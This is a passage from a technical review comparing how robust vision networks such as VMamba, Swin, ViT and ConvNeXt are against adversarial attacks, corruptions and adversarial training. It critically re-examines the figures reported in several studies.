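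The network under attack is the same in both PGD columns, and only the attacker's gradient differs. If an attack gets stronger when it ignores part of the gradient, that part was misleading the attacker, which is a form of gradient masking. Du and colleagues instead interpret the last column as evidence that Δ defends the larger networks. The stronger attack shows that VMamba-B's robust accuracy is at most 23.2%, only 1.6 points above Swin-B's under ordinary PGD. The smaller versions keep larger leads, 21 points for VMamba-T and 9.5 for VMamba-S, though a similar search for a better attack might lower Swin's scores too.

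The correction also changes the effect of size. Du and colleagues report that VMamba's robustness stops improving beyond the small version. Taking the stronger attack for each network gives 28.3% for tiny, 27.8% for small and 23.2% for base, so the largest network is the easiest to attack.

Ignoring the gradient through B weakened the attack, whereas ignoring Δ's gradient strengthened it. Without B's gradient, accuracy rose by 11.1 points for VMamba-S and by 8 for VMamba-B. Ignoring C's gradient raised VMamba-B's accuracy by 9.1 points and barely changed that of the smaller networks. The attacker therefore exploits the input-dependent weights, but most of the accuracy loss doesn't depend on them, since VMamba-S still fell from 83.5% to 45.6% when the attack ignored B's gradient.

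Ignoring A's gradient changed nothing in any network. Du and colleagues conclude that this gradient is hard to estimate with PGD. A simpler explanation is that A doesn't depend on the image, so no gradient reaches the pixels through it.

VMamba also withstood patch attacks better than Swin. With one random patch under attack, VMamba-T kept 50.7% accuracy, Swin-T 40.3% and DeiT-S 6.6%. With four patches, these fell to 11.5%, 2.2% and 0%. The attack, Patch-Fool, comes from work on vision transformers and may work better on them than on VMamba. Attacks on patches near the centre harmed VMamba-T most. Du and colleagues link this to scans finishing there, but scans by row and column finish at the image's edges, and a central patch is more likely to cover the main object.

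*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller advantage. It uses a later version of VMamba and an apparently easier set of images, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those of Du and colleagues.

| Network | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 36.4 | 20.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
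| Swin-T | 28.9 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| VMamba-T | 42.9 | 24.0 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 51.3 | 31.0 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| Swin-B | 54.8 | 30.1 | 9.8 | 0.7 |
| VMamba-B | 51.2 | 33.1 | 9.9 | 0.4 |

VMamba-T scores highest among the tiny networks, but at the base size the three networks are within 3 points of each other at 1/255, and VMamba-B and Swin-B are level at 2/255. A ResNet-50 scored 29.7% at 1/255, above all three tiny networks, so the mixer is not the main influence on these scores. FGSM is a poor test of robustness at a large budget, since it leaves VMamba-B with 51.2% accuracy at 8/255, while PGD with half that budget leaves 0.4%.

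Neither study ran AutoAttack. Given the misleading gradient through Δ, the gradient-free Square Attack would be especially useful here.

How well an attack transfers between networks seems to depend more on their layout than on their token mixers. In tests by Du and colleagues, PGD images made on Swin-S reduced VMamba-S's accuracy from 83.5% to 76.1%, while images made on DeiT-S reduced it only to 79.6%. Swin and DeiT both use attention, but Swin shares VMamba's staged grid.

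### Corruptions and missing patches

Malik and colleagues measured corruption error on 5,000 ImageNet images with 19 corruptions, relative to ResNet-50 instead of AlexNet. VMamba scored 65.1, 53.1 and 53.8 at the tiny, small and base sizes. ConvNeXt scored 67.6, 59.5 and 56.9, and Swin scored 77.9, 63.0 and 65.0. VMamba had the lowest error at each size, but its error again did not fall from small to base.

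They also tested MambaVision, which combines state space layers with self-attention. Its printed averages of 66.6, 50.5 and 49.6 don't match its scores on the individual corruptions, which average a worse 73.5, 67.3 and 60.4. By the recalculated averages, the small MambaVision does worse than Swin-S. Noise is its main weakness. On Gaussian noise, the tiny version scored 115.3, worse than ResNet-50, while VMamba-T scored 56.8. Adding attention to a state space model evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to noise, though MambaVision and VMamba differ in other ways too.

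Du and colleagues found that VMamba clearly beat Swin on ImageNet-R, where VMamba-T scored 45.5% and Swin-T 41.2%. On ImageNet-A, VMamba-T beat Swin-T by 5.8 points, but VMamba-B trailed Swin-B by 0.6.

The evidence is mixed on whether a scan depends heavily on having every patch present and in order. Both studies found that Swin is more robust than VMamba when many patches are missing. With about half of the 16 by 16 patches blank, Malik and colleagues measured 91.1% for Swin-T, 86.5% for VMamba-T and 70.1% for ConvNeXt-T. The studies disagree about shuffled patches. Du and colleagues found VMamba more sensitive than Swin, while Malik and colleagues found it generally less sensitive. The differences Malik and colleagues found are small, and which model does better changes with the number of pieces the image is cut into, so they don't establish that either mixer is better.

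### State space models after adversarial training

Malik and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its attacked version, then attacked them with 100 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. On Imagenette, a small dataset of full-size photographs, VMamba-T did best on both clean and attacked images, Swin-T was close behind, and ViT-T was the least robust. The ranking changed on CIFAR-10, where ViT did better than VMamba. Malik and colleagues point out that the smaller images provide far fewer patches. They did not check the rankings with AutoAttack.

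*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) did use AutoAttack, but on much smaller networks. Each had four layers and processed a CIFAR-10 image as a sequence of 1,024 pixels. The networks tested were S4, DSS and S5, which have fixed weights; Mamba, whose weights depend on the input; and Mega, which combines a fixed moving average with attention. The perturbation budget was 0.031 (about 8/255) for both training and testing.

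| Network | PGD training: clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack | TRADES: clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 64.7 | 36.2 | 30.9 | 63.9 | 36.0 | 30.6 |
| DSS | 64.9 | 37.3 | 31.7 | 65.1 | 37.4 | 32.6 |
| S5 | 53.9 | 31.5 | 28.9 | 57.7 | 31.3 | 26.6 |
| Mamba | 58.7 | 36.0 | 33.1 | 60.9 | 34.8 | 29.9 |
| Mega | 72.5 | 40.5 | 25.8 | 71.0 | 43.7 | 37.5 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that attention gives the best robustness. On CIFAR-10, the ranking under AutoAttack depends on the training method. Mega leads by 5 points after TRADES training, but after PGD training it comes last and Mamba comes first. Under the PGD attack, the PGD-trained Mega comes first.

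Qi and colleagues also report that Mega overfits to the training attacks, citing a fall in its PGD accuracy from 40.5% to 30.7% later in training. AutoAttack accuracy fell by only 0.5 points over the same period. Most of the drop in PGD accuracy therefore arose because PGD had overestimated Mega's robustness earlier in training. They saved the network when its PGD accuracy on the test set was highest, which favours moments when PGD happens to work badly.

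PGD and AutoAttack gave very different scores on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. After PGD training, all five networks scored above 99.8% under PGD but below 1% under AutoAttack. After TRADES training, the three networks with fixed weights scored 81% to 89% under AutoAttack, while the two with input-dependent mixing scored much lower, at 53% for Mamba and 11% for Mega. This is the opposite of the TRADES result for Mega on CIFAR-10.

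### Do input-dependent parameters help?

Qi and colleagues offer a theory of why adversarial training helps pure state space models so little. They bound the expected change in the output from below:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y'-y\|^2 \;\ge\; \mu^2 c_1 \sum_{j=1}^{L}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{j-1}|\lambda_i^{\min}|\Big]\big(\bar C_j \bar B_j\big)^2$$

Here μ is the average perturbation of a token, c₁ is a positive constant, L is the sequence length and λ_i^min is the smallest eigenvalue of Ā_i in absolute value. They argue that a model with fixed parameters can't get below this limit, which grows with L. But the limit is zero for any perturbation that averages to zero. Training can lower the limit by shrinking B and C, although this weakens the useful signal too.

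For Mamba, they argue that the error can explode as Δ approaches zero, because B̄ contains the inverse of ΔA. But the other factors in the formula for B̄ shrink at the same time, so B̄ doesn't explode. In the one-number example, B̄ = (1 − e^(−Δ))B, which goes to zero.

In their measurements after TRADES training, the relative difference between clean and attacked features grew more than 40-fold across Mamba's state space layers, far more than in the models with fixed parameters. The real cause may be that these layers multiply the input by itself. B and C are linear functions of the token, so a token's direct contribution to its own output, C B̄ x, contains the input three times. If Δ stays the same, doubling the input makes this term eight times as large.

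In Mega, the attention layers reduced the difference between clean and attacked features, by over 90% on training images and about 60% on test images. Qi and colleagues suspected that attention helps by rescaling the output of the state space layer, and they tested this with a much simpler module:

$$y_k \leftarrow \sigma(L_1 y_k)\odot y_k + \sigma(L_2 y_k)$$

L₁ and L₂ are learned linear layers, and σ is an activation function. The module rescales each token using only that token's features, so it doesn't mix information between tokens. With ReLU as the activation, it raised DSS's AutoAttack accuracy after TRADES training from 32.6% to 37.6%, about the same as Mega's 37.5%. S4's accuracy rose from 30.6% to 35.9%.

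In this setting, a network can gain as much from rescaling each token as from attention between tokens. The extra layers also add capacity, and Qi and colleagues don't report a control network of equal size. The gain also depends on the training method. After PGD training, the same module raised DSS's accuracy under PGD from 37.3% to 40.7% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 31.7% to 28.5%.

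## Comparing token mixers after adversarial training

Those adversarially trained state space models were small or used small datasets. Other researchers have adversarially trained transformers, pooling networks and CNNs on full ImageNet images and tested them with AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, a much stricter test than in most of the ablations. After adversarial training, scores at this budget mostly lie between 30% and 60% instead of near zero, so differences between mixers can be seen.

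Adversarial training can also remove differences that standard training creates, such as the advantage of frozen random filters over trained ones. An advantage that remains after adversarial training is therefore stronger evidence for a mixer. But adversarial training often goes wrong, so the training recipe matters even more than usual.

### Four mixers and two recipes

Debenedetti and colleagues trained networks with four different mixers on ImageNet-1k for 110 epochs using a one-step attack, then tested them with AutoAttack on 5,000 validation images. The table compares their light recipe with the older, heavily augmented one. GFLOPs are billions of operations per image. The last column shows results for networks trained and attacked with a Euclidean (l2) budget of 3.0.

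| Network | Token mixer | Parameters (millions) | GFLOPs | Clean, light recipe | AutoAttack, light recipe | AutoAttack, older recipe | AutoAttack, l2, light recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoolFormer-M12 | Average pooling | 22 | 3.2 | 66.16 | 34.72 | 34.08 | 36.04 |
| DeiT-S | Self-attention | 22 | 4.6 | 66.80 | 37.90 | 32.70 | 36.20 |
| XCiT-S12 | Cross-covariance attention and depthwise convolution | 26 | 4.8 | 72.34 | 41.78 | 28.70 | 39.94 |
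| ConvNeXt-T | Depthwise convolution | 29 | 4.5 | 71.64 | 44.44 | Collapsed | 41.44 |

With the light recipe, convolution ranks first and pooling last. Each score has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so the gaps are too large to come from the choice of test images.

The older recipe ranks PoolFormer first, DeiT second and XCiT last, the reverse of their order under the light recipe. Switching to the light recipe added 13.1 points to XCiT's score, 5.2 to DeiT's and only 0.6 to PoolFormer's. A researcher who used only the older recipe would have concluded that pooling is the most robust of the three mixers.

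Higher clean accuracy explains most of XCiT's lead over DeiT-S. Trained with the light recipe, DeiT-S kept 56.7% of its clean accuracy under attack. At that rate, XCiT would have scored 41.0%, only 0.7 points below its actual score. ConvNeXt-T would have scored 40.6%, so clean accuracy doesn't explain 3.8 points of its 6.5-point lead over DeiT-S.

### What differs besides the mixer

Debenedetti and colleagues trained DeiT-S with a weight decay of 0.5 but kept PoolFormer at the older value of 0.05, because its training collapsed at 0.5. DeiT-S scored 3.2 points higher, but weight decay alone might account for its lead, since the same increase raised XCiT's score by 3.0 points. With the older recipe, both networks had the same settings, and PoolFormer scored 1.4 points higher than DeiT-S with 30% less computation.

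Attention may still be better than pooling. If PoolFormer's staged grid and the convolutions between its stages help after adversarial training, they could hide an advantage of attention.

Unlike DeiT, XCiT creates its tokens with four convolutional layers, uses batch normalisation between its depthwise convolutions, and adds the class token only near the end. Singh and colleagues gained 2.6 to 5.2 points by giving ViT-S a convolutional embedding, which could account for XCiT's whole lead of 3.9 points. ConvNeXt-T reduces the resolution of its grid in stages and has about 30% more parameters than DeiT-S.

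To choose a network for their recipe search, Debenedetti and colleagues compared three kinds of transformer on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Under attack by only the first component of AutoAttack, DeiT-S scored 33.3%, CaiT-S12 35.8% and XCiT-S12 54.8%. CaiT's patches attend to one another just as DeiT's do, but CaiT adds the class token only in its last two blocks and scales the output of each half-block by learned factors, so its small gain over DeiT doesn't come from the token mixer. CaiT's retention was lower than DeiT's, at 51.1% against 53.3%.

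XCiT's 21-point lead over DeiT-S on 100 classes did not carry over to the full ImageNet-1k, where XCiT-S12 scored 4 points below DeiT-S with the older training recipe. The 100-class comparison appears to have used the same recipe, since a smaller XCiT in it has exactly the same scores as the baseline of the later recipe search. Results on 100 classes are therefore a poor guide to how these mixers rank on 1,000.

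### How far to trust the attack

AutoAttack could overstate a network's robustness, even after adversarial training, if attention or channel attention masked the gradient. To test for this, Debenedetti and colleagues raised ε, checked Square Attack, and ran PGD on XCiT-S12 with 1 to 500 steps. The PGD loss stopped rising at about 100 steps, and attacks from 20 random starting points ended at almost the same loss. A robust ResNet-50 behaved the same way, so XCiT seems no harder to attack properly than a CNN.

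In these checks, 2,344 of the 5,000 images reportedly withstood all four attacks. That is 46.9%, which doesn't match the 41.78% reported for XCiT-S12. The count may come from a different network.

They also measured how close a short attack comes to a long one. If δ_k is the perturbation after k steps and δ_200 the one after 200, the relative difference in loss is

$$d_k = \frac{L(x+\delta_k) - L(x+\delta_{200})}{L(x+\delta_{200})}$$

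A value near zero means the short attack is almost as strong as the long one. One-step attacks came closer to full strength on XCiT and ConvNeXt than on ResNet-50, so those two models trained on more effective adversarial examples. Debenedetti and colleagues think this helps explain the two models' robustness. If so, the benefit isn't specific to attention, because ConvNeXt has none. It also depends on the training recipe, since one-step attacks were very weak on the XCiT trained with an older recipe.

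### Replacing attention with convolution in a ViT

Singh and colleagues made a much closer comparison by training ViT-S and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S keeps ViT's 16-pixel patches and single grid but mixes tokens by depthwise convolution. The two networks have almost the same number of parameters (22.1 and 22.3 million) and need similar computation. The table gives their AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 as the training recipe improves.

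| Training recipe | Patch embedding: convolution | Patch embedding: attention | Convolutional embedding: convolution | Convolutional embedding: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 31.7 | 31.8 | 33.5 | 34.4 |
| + start from a standardly trained network | 38.9 | 39.1 | 41.8 | 44.3 |
| + heavy augmentation | 38.5 | 39.2 | 42.1 | 44.0 |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 45.9 | 48.1 |

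With the ordinary patch embedding, attention and convolution differ by at most 0.7 points under every recipe. Attention therefore adds no measurable robustness here, even though it can use information from the whole image and its weights depend on the content.

With the convolutional embedding, attention leads by about 2 points in the last three rows. Higher clean accuracy explains only part of this lead: 1.0 of the 2.5 points in the second row, 0.2 of the 1.9 points in the third, and about 1.5 of the 2.2 points after 300 epochs. The three rows aren't independent repetitions, because they all start from the same pair of standardly trained networks. Still, attention may work best when another part of the network handles fine local detail, since the embedding helped ViT-S more than it helped a network that already had convolutions throughout.

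The layout made a larger difference than the mixer. ConvNeXt-T uses the same kind of convolution as Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, but on a staged grid. With its own patch embedding, it scored 48.6% after 300 epochs, 4.4 points more than the isotropic network. ConvNeXt-T has 28% more parameters, which may explain part of the gap, but the result suggests that its lead over DeiT-S in the earlier table comes largely from its layout. Fine early grids made DeiT-Ti easier to attack after standard training, but ConvNeXt-T starts with patches of 4 by 4 pixels and is still more robust than Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, perhaps because adversarial training discourages it from relying on fragile detail.

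Even the close comparison between attention and convolution depends on the test image size. When Singh and colleagues enlarged the test images to the best size for each network, Isotropic ConvNeXt-S rose to 46.4% and ViT-S only to 44.2%. With the convolutional embedding, ViT-S stayed ahead, at 49.3% against 48.1%. ViT-S may have gained less because ViT needs interpolated positional embeddings at a new image size, while convolution doesn't. The two networks also differ outside the mixer, since ViT normally has a class token while ConvNeXt averages over positions.

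### Window attention and unfamiliar attacks

Singh and colleagues also collected results for larger networks, including some from other groups. The table pairs networks that have the same source and number of epochs. All six were trained against l-infinity attacks, so the l2 and l1 columns show how well their robustness extends to other kinds of perturbation.

| Network | Token mixer | Epochs | Clean | l-infinity, 4/255 | l2, 2 | l1, 75 |
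|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Global attention | 90 | 70.4 | 43.0 | 47.3 | 27.1 |
| Swin-B | Window attention | 90 | 74.8 | 48.1 | 44.4 | 18.0 |
| ViT-B, convolutional embedding | Global attention | 250 | 76.3 | 54.7 | 56.3 | 32.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional embedding | Convolution | 250 | 75.9 | 56.1 | 49.1 | 23.3 |
| Swin-B | Window attention | 300 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 47.9 | 23.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolution | 300 | 76.0 | 55.8 | 44.7 | 21.2 |

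The last pair is the best test of attention in a staged network, because ConvNeXt borrows much of its design from Swin. The l-infinity scores differ by 0.3 points, well within the sampling error. Swin-B did about 3 points better on the other two kinds of perturbation, which is some evidence that attention improves robustness, but each network was trained only once.

Swin-B also beat ViT-B by 5 points when both were trained for 90 epochs. Local windows therefore don't seem to harm robustness to the attack used in training, although Swin's advantage may come from its staged grid.

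ViT-B did much better than the staged networks under l2 and l1 attacks. Attention can't be the whole reason, since Swin-B also has attention but scored more like ConvNeXt-B. ViT-B's single grid is a plausible cause. Among the small networks with convolutional embeddings, Isotropic ConvNeXt-S scored 27.9% under l1 attacks, slightly above ViT-S (26.7%), while the staged ConvNeXt-T scored 24.5%.

The training recipe can also change this result. With the basic recipe and an ordinary patch embedding, ViT-S, which uses attention, scored 35.5% under l2 attacks, while Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which uses convolution, scored 20.8%. When both models started from weights from standard training, ConvNeXt scored higher, with 38.3% against 34.5%. Singh and colleagues conclude that neither ViT nor ConvNeXt is a clear winner overall.

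Scores from different studies can't settle the question, because the same network's score varies too much between them. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports 38.6% for Swin-B on ImageNet-1k, compared with 48.1% and 56.2% in the table. Debenedetti and colleagues cite 46.76% for Swin-S and 47.42% for another Swin-B, but point out that these networks were trained for about three times as many epochs as their own.

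### Other mixers and smaller datasets

Adversarial training also improved MLP-Mixer's robustness. Tang and colleagues trained Mixer-B/16 with their "half" scheme, a form of PGD training with a budget of 16/255. Its score against their set of attacks rose from 19.9% to 32.4% at the smallest test budgets, and from 0.1% to 13.5% at the middle budgets. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but here it rose from 62.6% to 68.3%, probably because the attacked images acted as data augmentation for a network that otherwise overfits. These scores don't come from AutoAttack, so they can't be used to rank Mixer against DeiT or ConvNeXt.

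Differences in robustness on ImageNet may not carry over to smaller images. At 8/255 on ImageNet, Debenedetti and colleagues' small XCiT had 25.0% robust accuracy, and Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional embedding had 29.6%. After further adversarial training, the two were almost level on CIFAR-10 (56.1% for XCiT and 56.0% for ConvNeXt) and on CIFAR-100 (32.2% and 32.3%), although ConvNeXt had higher clean accuracy on both datasets.

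Mo and colleagues found that the ranking of ordinary and window attention changes with the dataset. At 8/255, ViT-B beat Swin-B on CIFAR-10 by 49.1% to 46.9%, but Swin-B won on Imagenette by 74.6% to 67.0%. Their comparison of a CNN with window attention also depended on the dataset. ResNet-50 beat Swin-T by 5 points on CIFAR-10 but lost by nearly 11 on Imagenette.

The Imagenette result may overstate Swin's advantage over CNNs. Mo and colleagues used transformers pretrained on ImageNet-1k, which contains the Imagenette classes, but trained the CNNs with what they call the default setting. If the CNNs started from random weights, the comparison was unfair, because pretraining raised the transformers' AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 16 points on average.

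### Dropping attention's gradient during training

Rather than replace attention, Mo and colleagues changed how the training attack uses it. In each block, the attention half computes z′ = A(z) + z, where A is attention. Their method, attention random dropping, leaves this computation alone but multiplies attention's part of the gradient by a random number u:

$$\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = u\,\frac{\partial A(z)}{\partial z} + I$$

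u is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The probability starts at 1 and falls to 0 over the first 5 to 20 epochs, after which adversarial training continues as usual. When u is 0, the attacker can't see how changing one token would affect the others in that block.

A second method, perturbation random masking, removes the perturbation from randomly chosen patches while the attack runs and doesn't involve attention's gradient. The share of masked patches also falls from 1 to 0. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for some of the ten networks tested.

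| Network | CIFAR-10: neither | Attention dropping | Patch masking | Both | Imagenette: neither | Attention dropping | Patch masking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 49.1 | 49.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 67.0 | 68.2 | 69.2 | 69.6 |
| DeiT-Ti | 43.6 | 45.5 | 45.7 | 46.0 | 53.8 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 63.0 |
| DeiT-S | 47.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 63.4 | 65.8 | 65.0 | 65.8 |
| ConViT-S | 30.6 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 48.9 | 61.6 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 67.6 |
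| Swin-T | 44.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.3 | 71.8 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| Swin-B | 46.9 | 44.4 | 47.3 | 47.5 | 74.6 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 76.2 |

Most gains on CIFAR-10 are below 2 points, and attention dropping alone lowered Swin-B's score by 2.5 points. ConViT gained more because ordinary adversarial training had largely failed on it, and both methods fixed that. Its final score was about the same as DeiT-S's, so its built-in preference for nearby tokens added little once training worked. The Imagenette scores move in steps of 0.2 points, which implies only 500 test images and a sampling error of about 2 points, so most of the gains there could be due to chance.

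Patch masking did at least as well as attention dropping on CIFAR-10 in eight of the ten networks, which suggests that the benefit comes from weakening the attack early in training. In a ViT that classifies from its class token, dropping attention's gradient in every block leaves no path from the label back to the patches, so the attack has no gradient to follow at the very start of training. Both methods therefore resemble the light recipe's gradual increase of ε. Comparing them directly with that recipe would show whether attention's gradient needs special treatment. Mo and colleagues chose the warm-up length separately for each network and method, which slightly favours the two methods over the baseline.

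Without gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient at each update, ViT-B and DeiT-S, which use global attention, never did better than guessing on either dataset. Swin-B lost less than half a point of accuracy on CIFAR-10, and CNNs were hardly affected. A comparison without clipping would have wrongly suggested that global attention is useless for adversarial training.

Training with a one-step attack can also cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist that attack but loses its robustness to attacks with more steps. *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022) found one-step training very unstable for ViTs. Randomly zeroing part of attention's output stabilised it, but so did randomly dropping patches from the input, which saves computation and doesn't change the attention mechanism. The paper then uses attention to choose which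 patches to drop.

*SORA* (2026) reports that ViT-S is less prone to catastrophic overfitting than ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of medical images. ResNet-type networks were still generally more robust on these small datasets.

### The leading robust networks

The top entry on the ImageNet leaderboard in Bunzel's 2026 survey is a Swin-L with 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% under AutoAttack. It mixes tokens with window attention and uses MeanSparse, an operator added after adversarial training that removes small variations of the network's features around their mean. The newest of the 30 entries dates from 2024. All but one use no training data beyond ImageNet-1k, so the leaderboard provides little evidence about how mixers compare when trained on much more data.

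Convolution is now used almost as much as window attention. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) attributes strong earlier results on ImageNet to two larger models, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still uses both, along with an adversarially trained ViT-B and ResNet-101. It examined the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet entries as of February 2025. Seven were the base and large versions of Swin and ConvNeXt, or networks built on the large versions.

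The top ImageNet score is hard to interpret because the Swin-L that achieved it uses MeanSparse. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, RobustBench lists a MeanSparse network at 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack, which approximates the gradient through the operator that MeanSparse adds. The lower score is below the 73.71% of a plain WideResNet-94-16, a CNN. If the Swin-L's ImageNet score fell by a similar amount, it would be about 60%.
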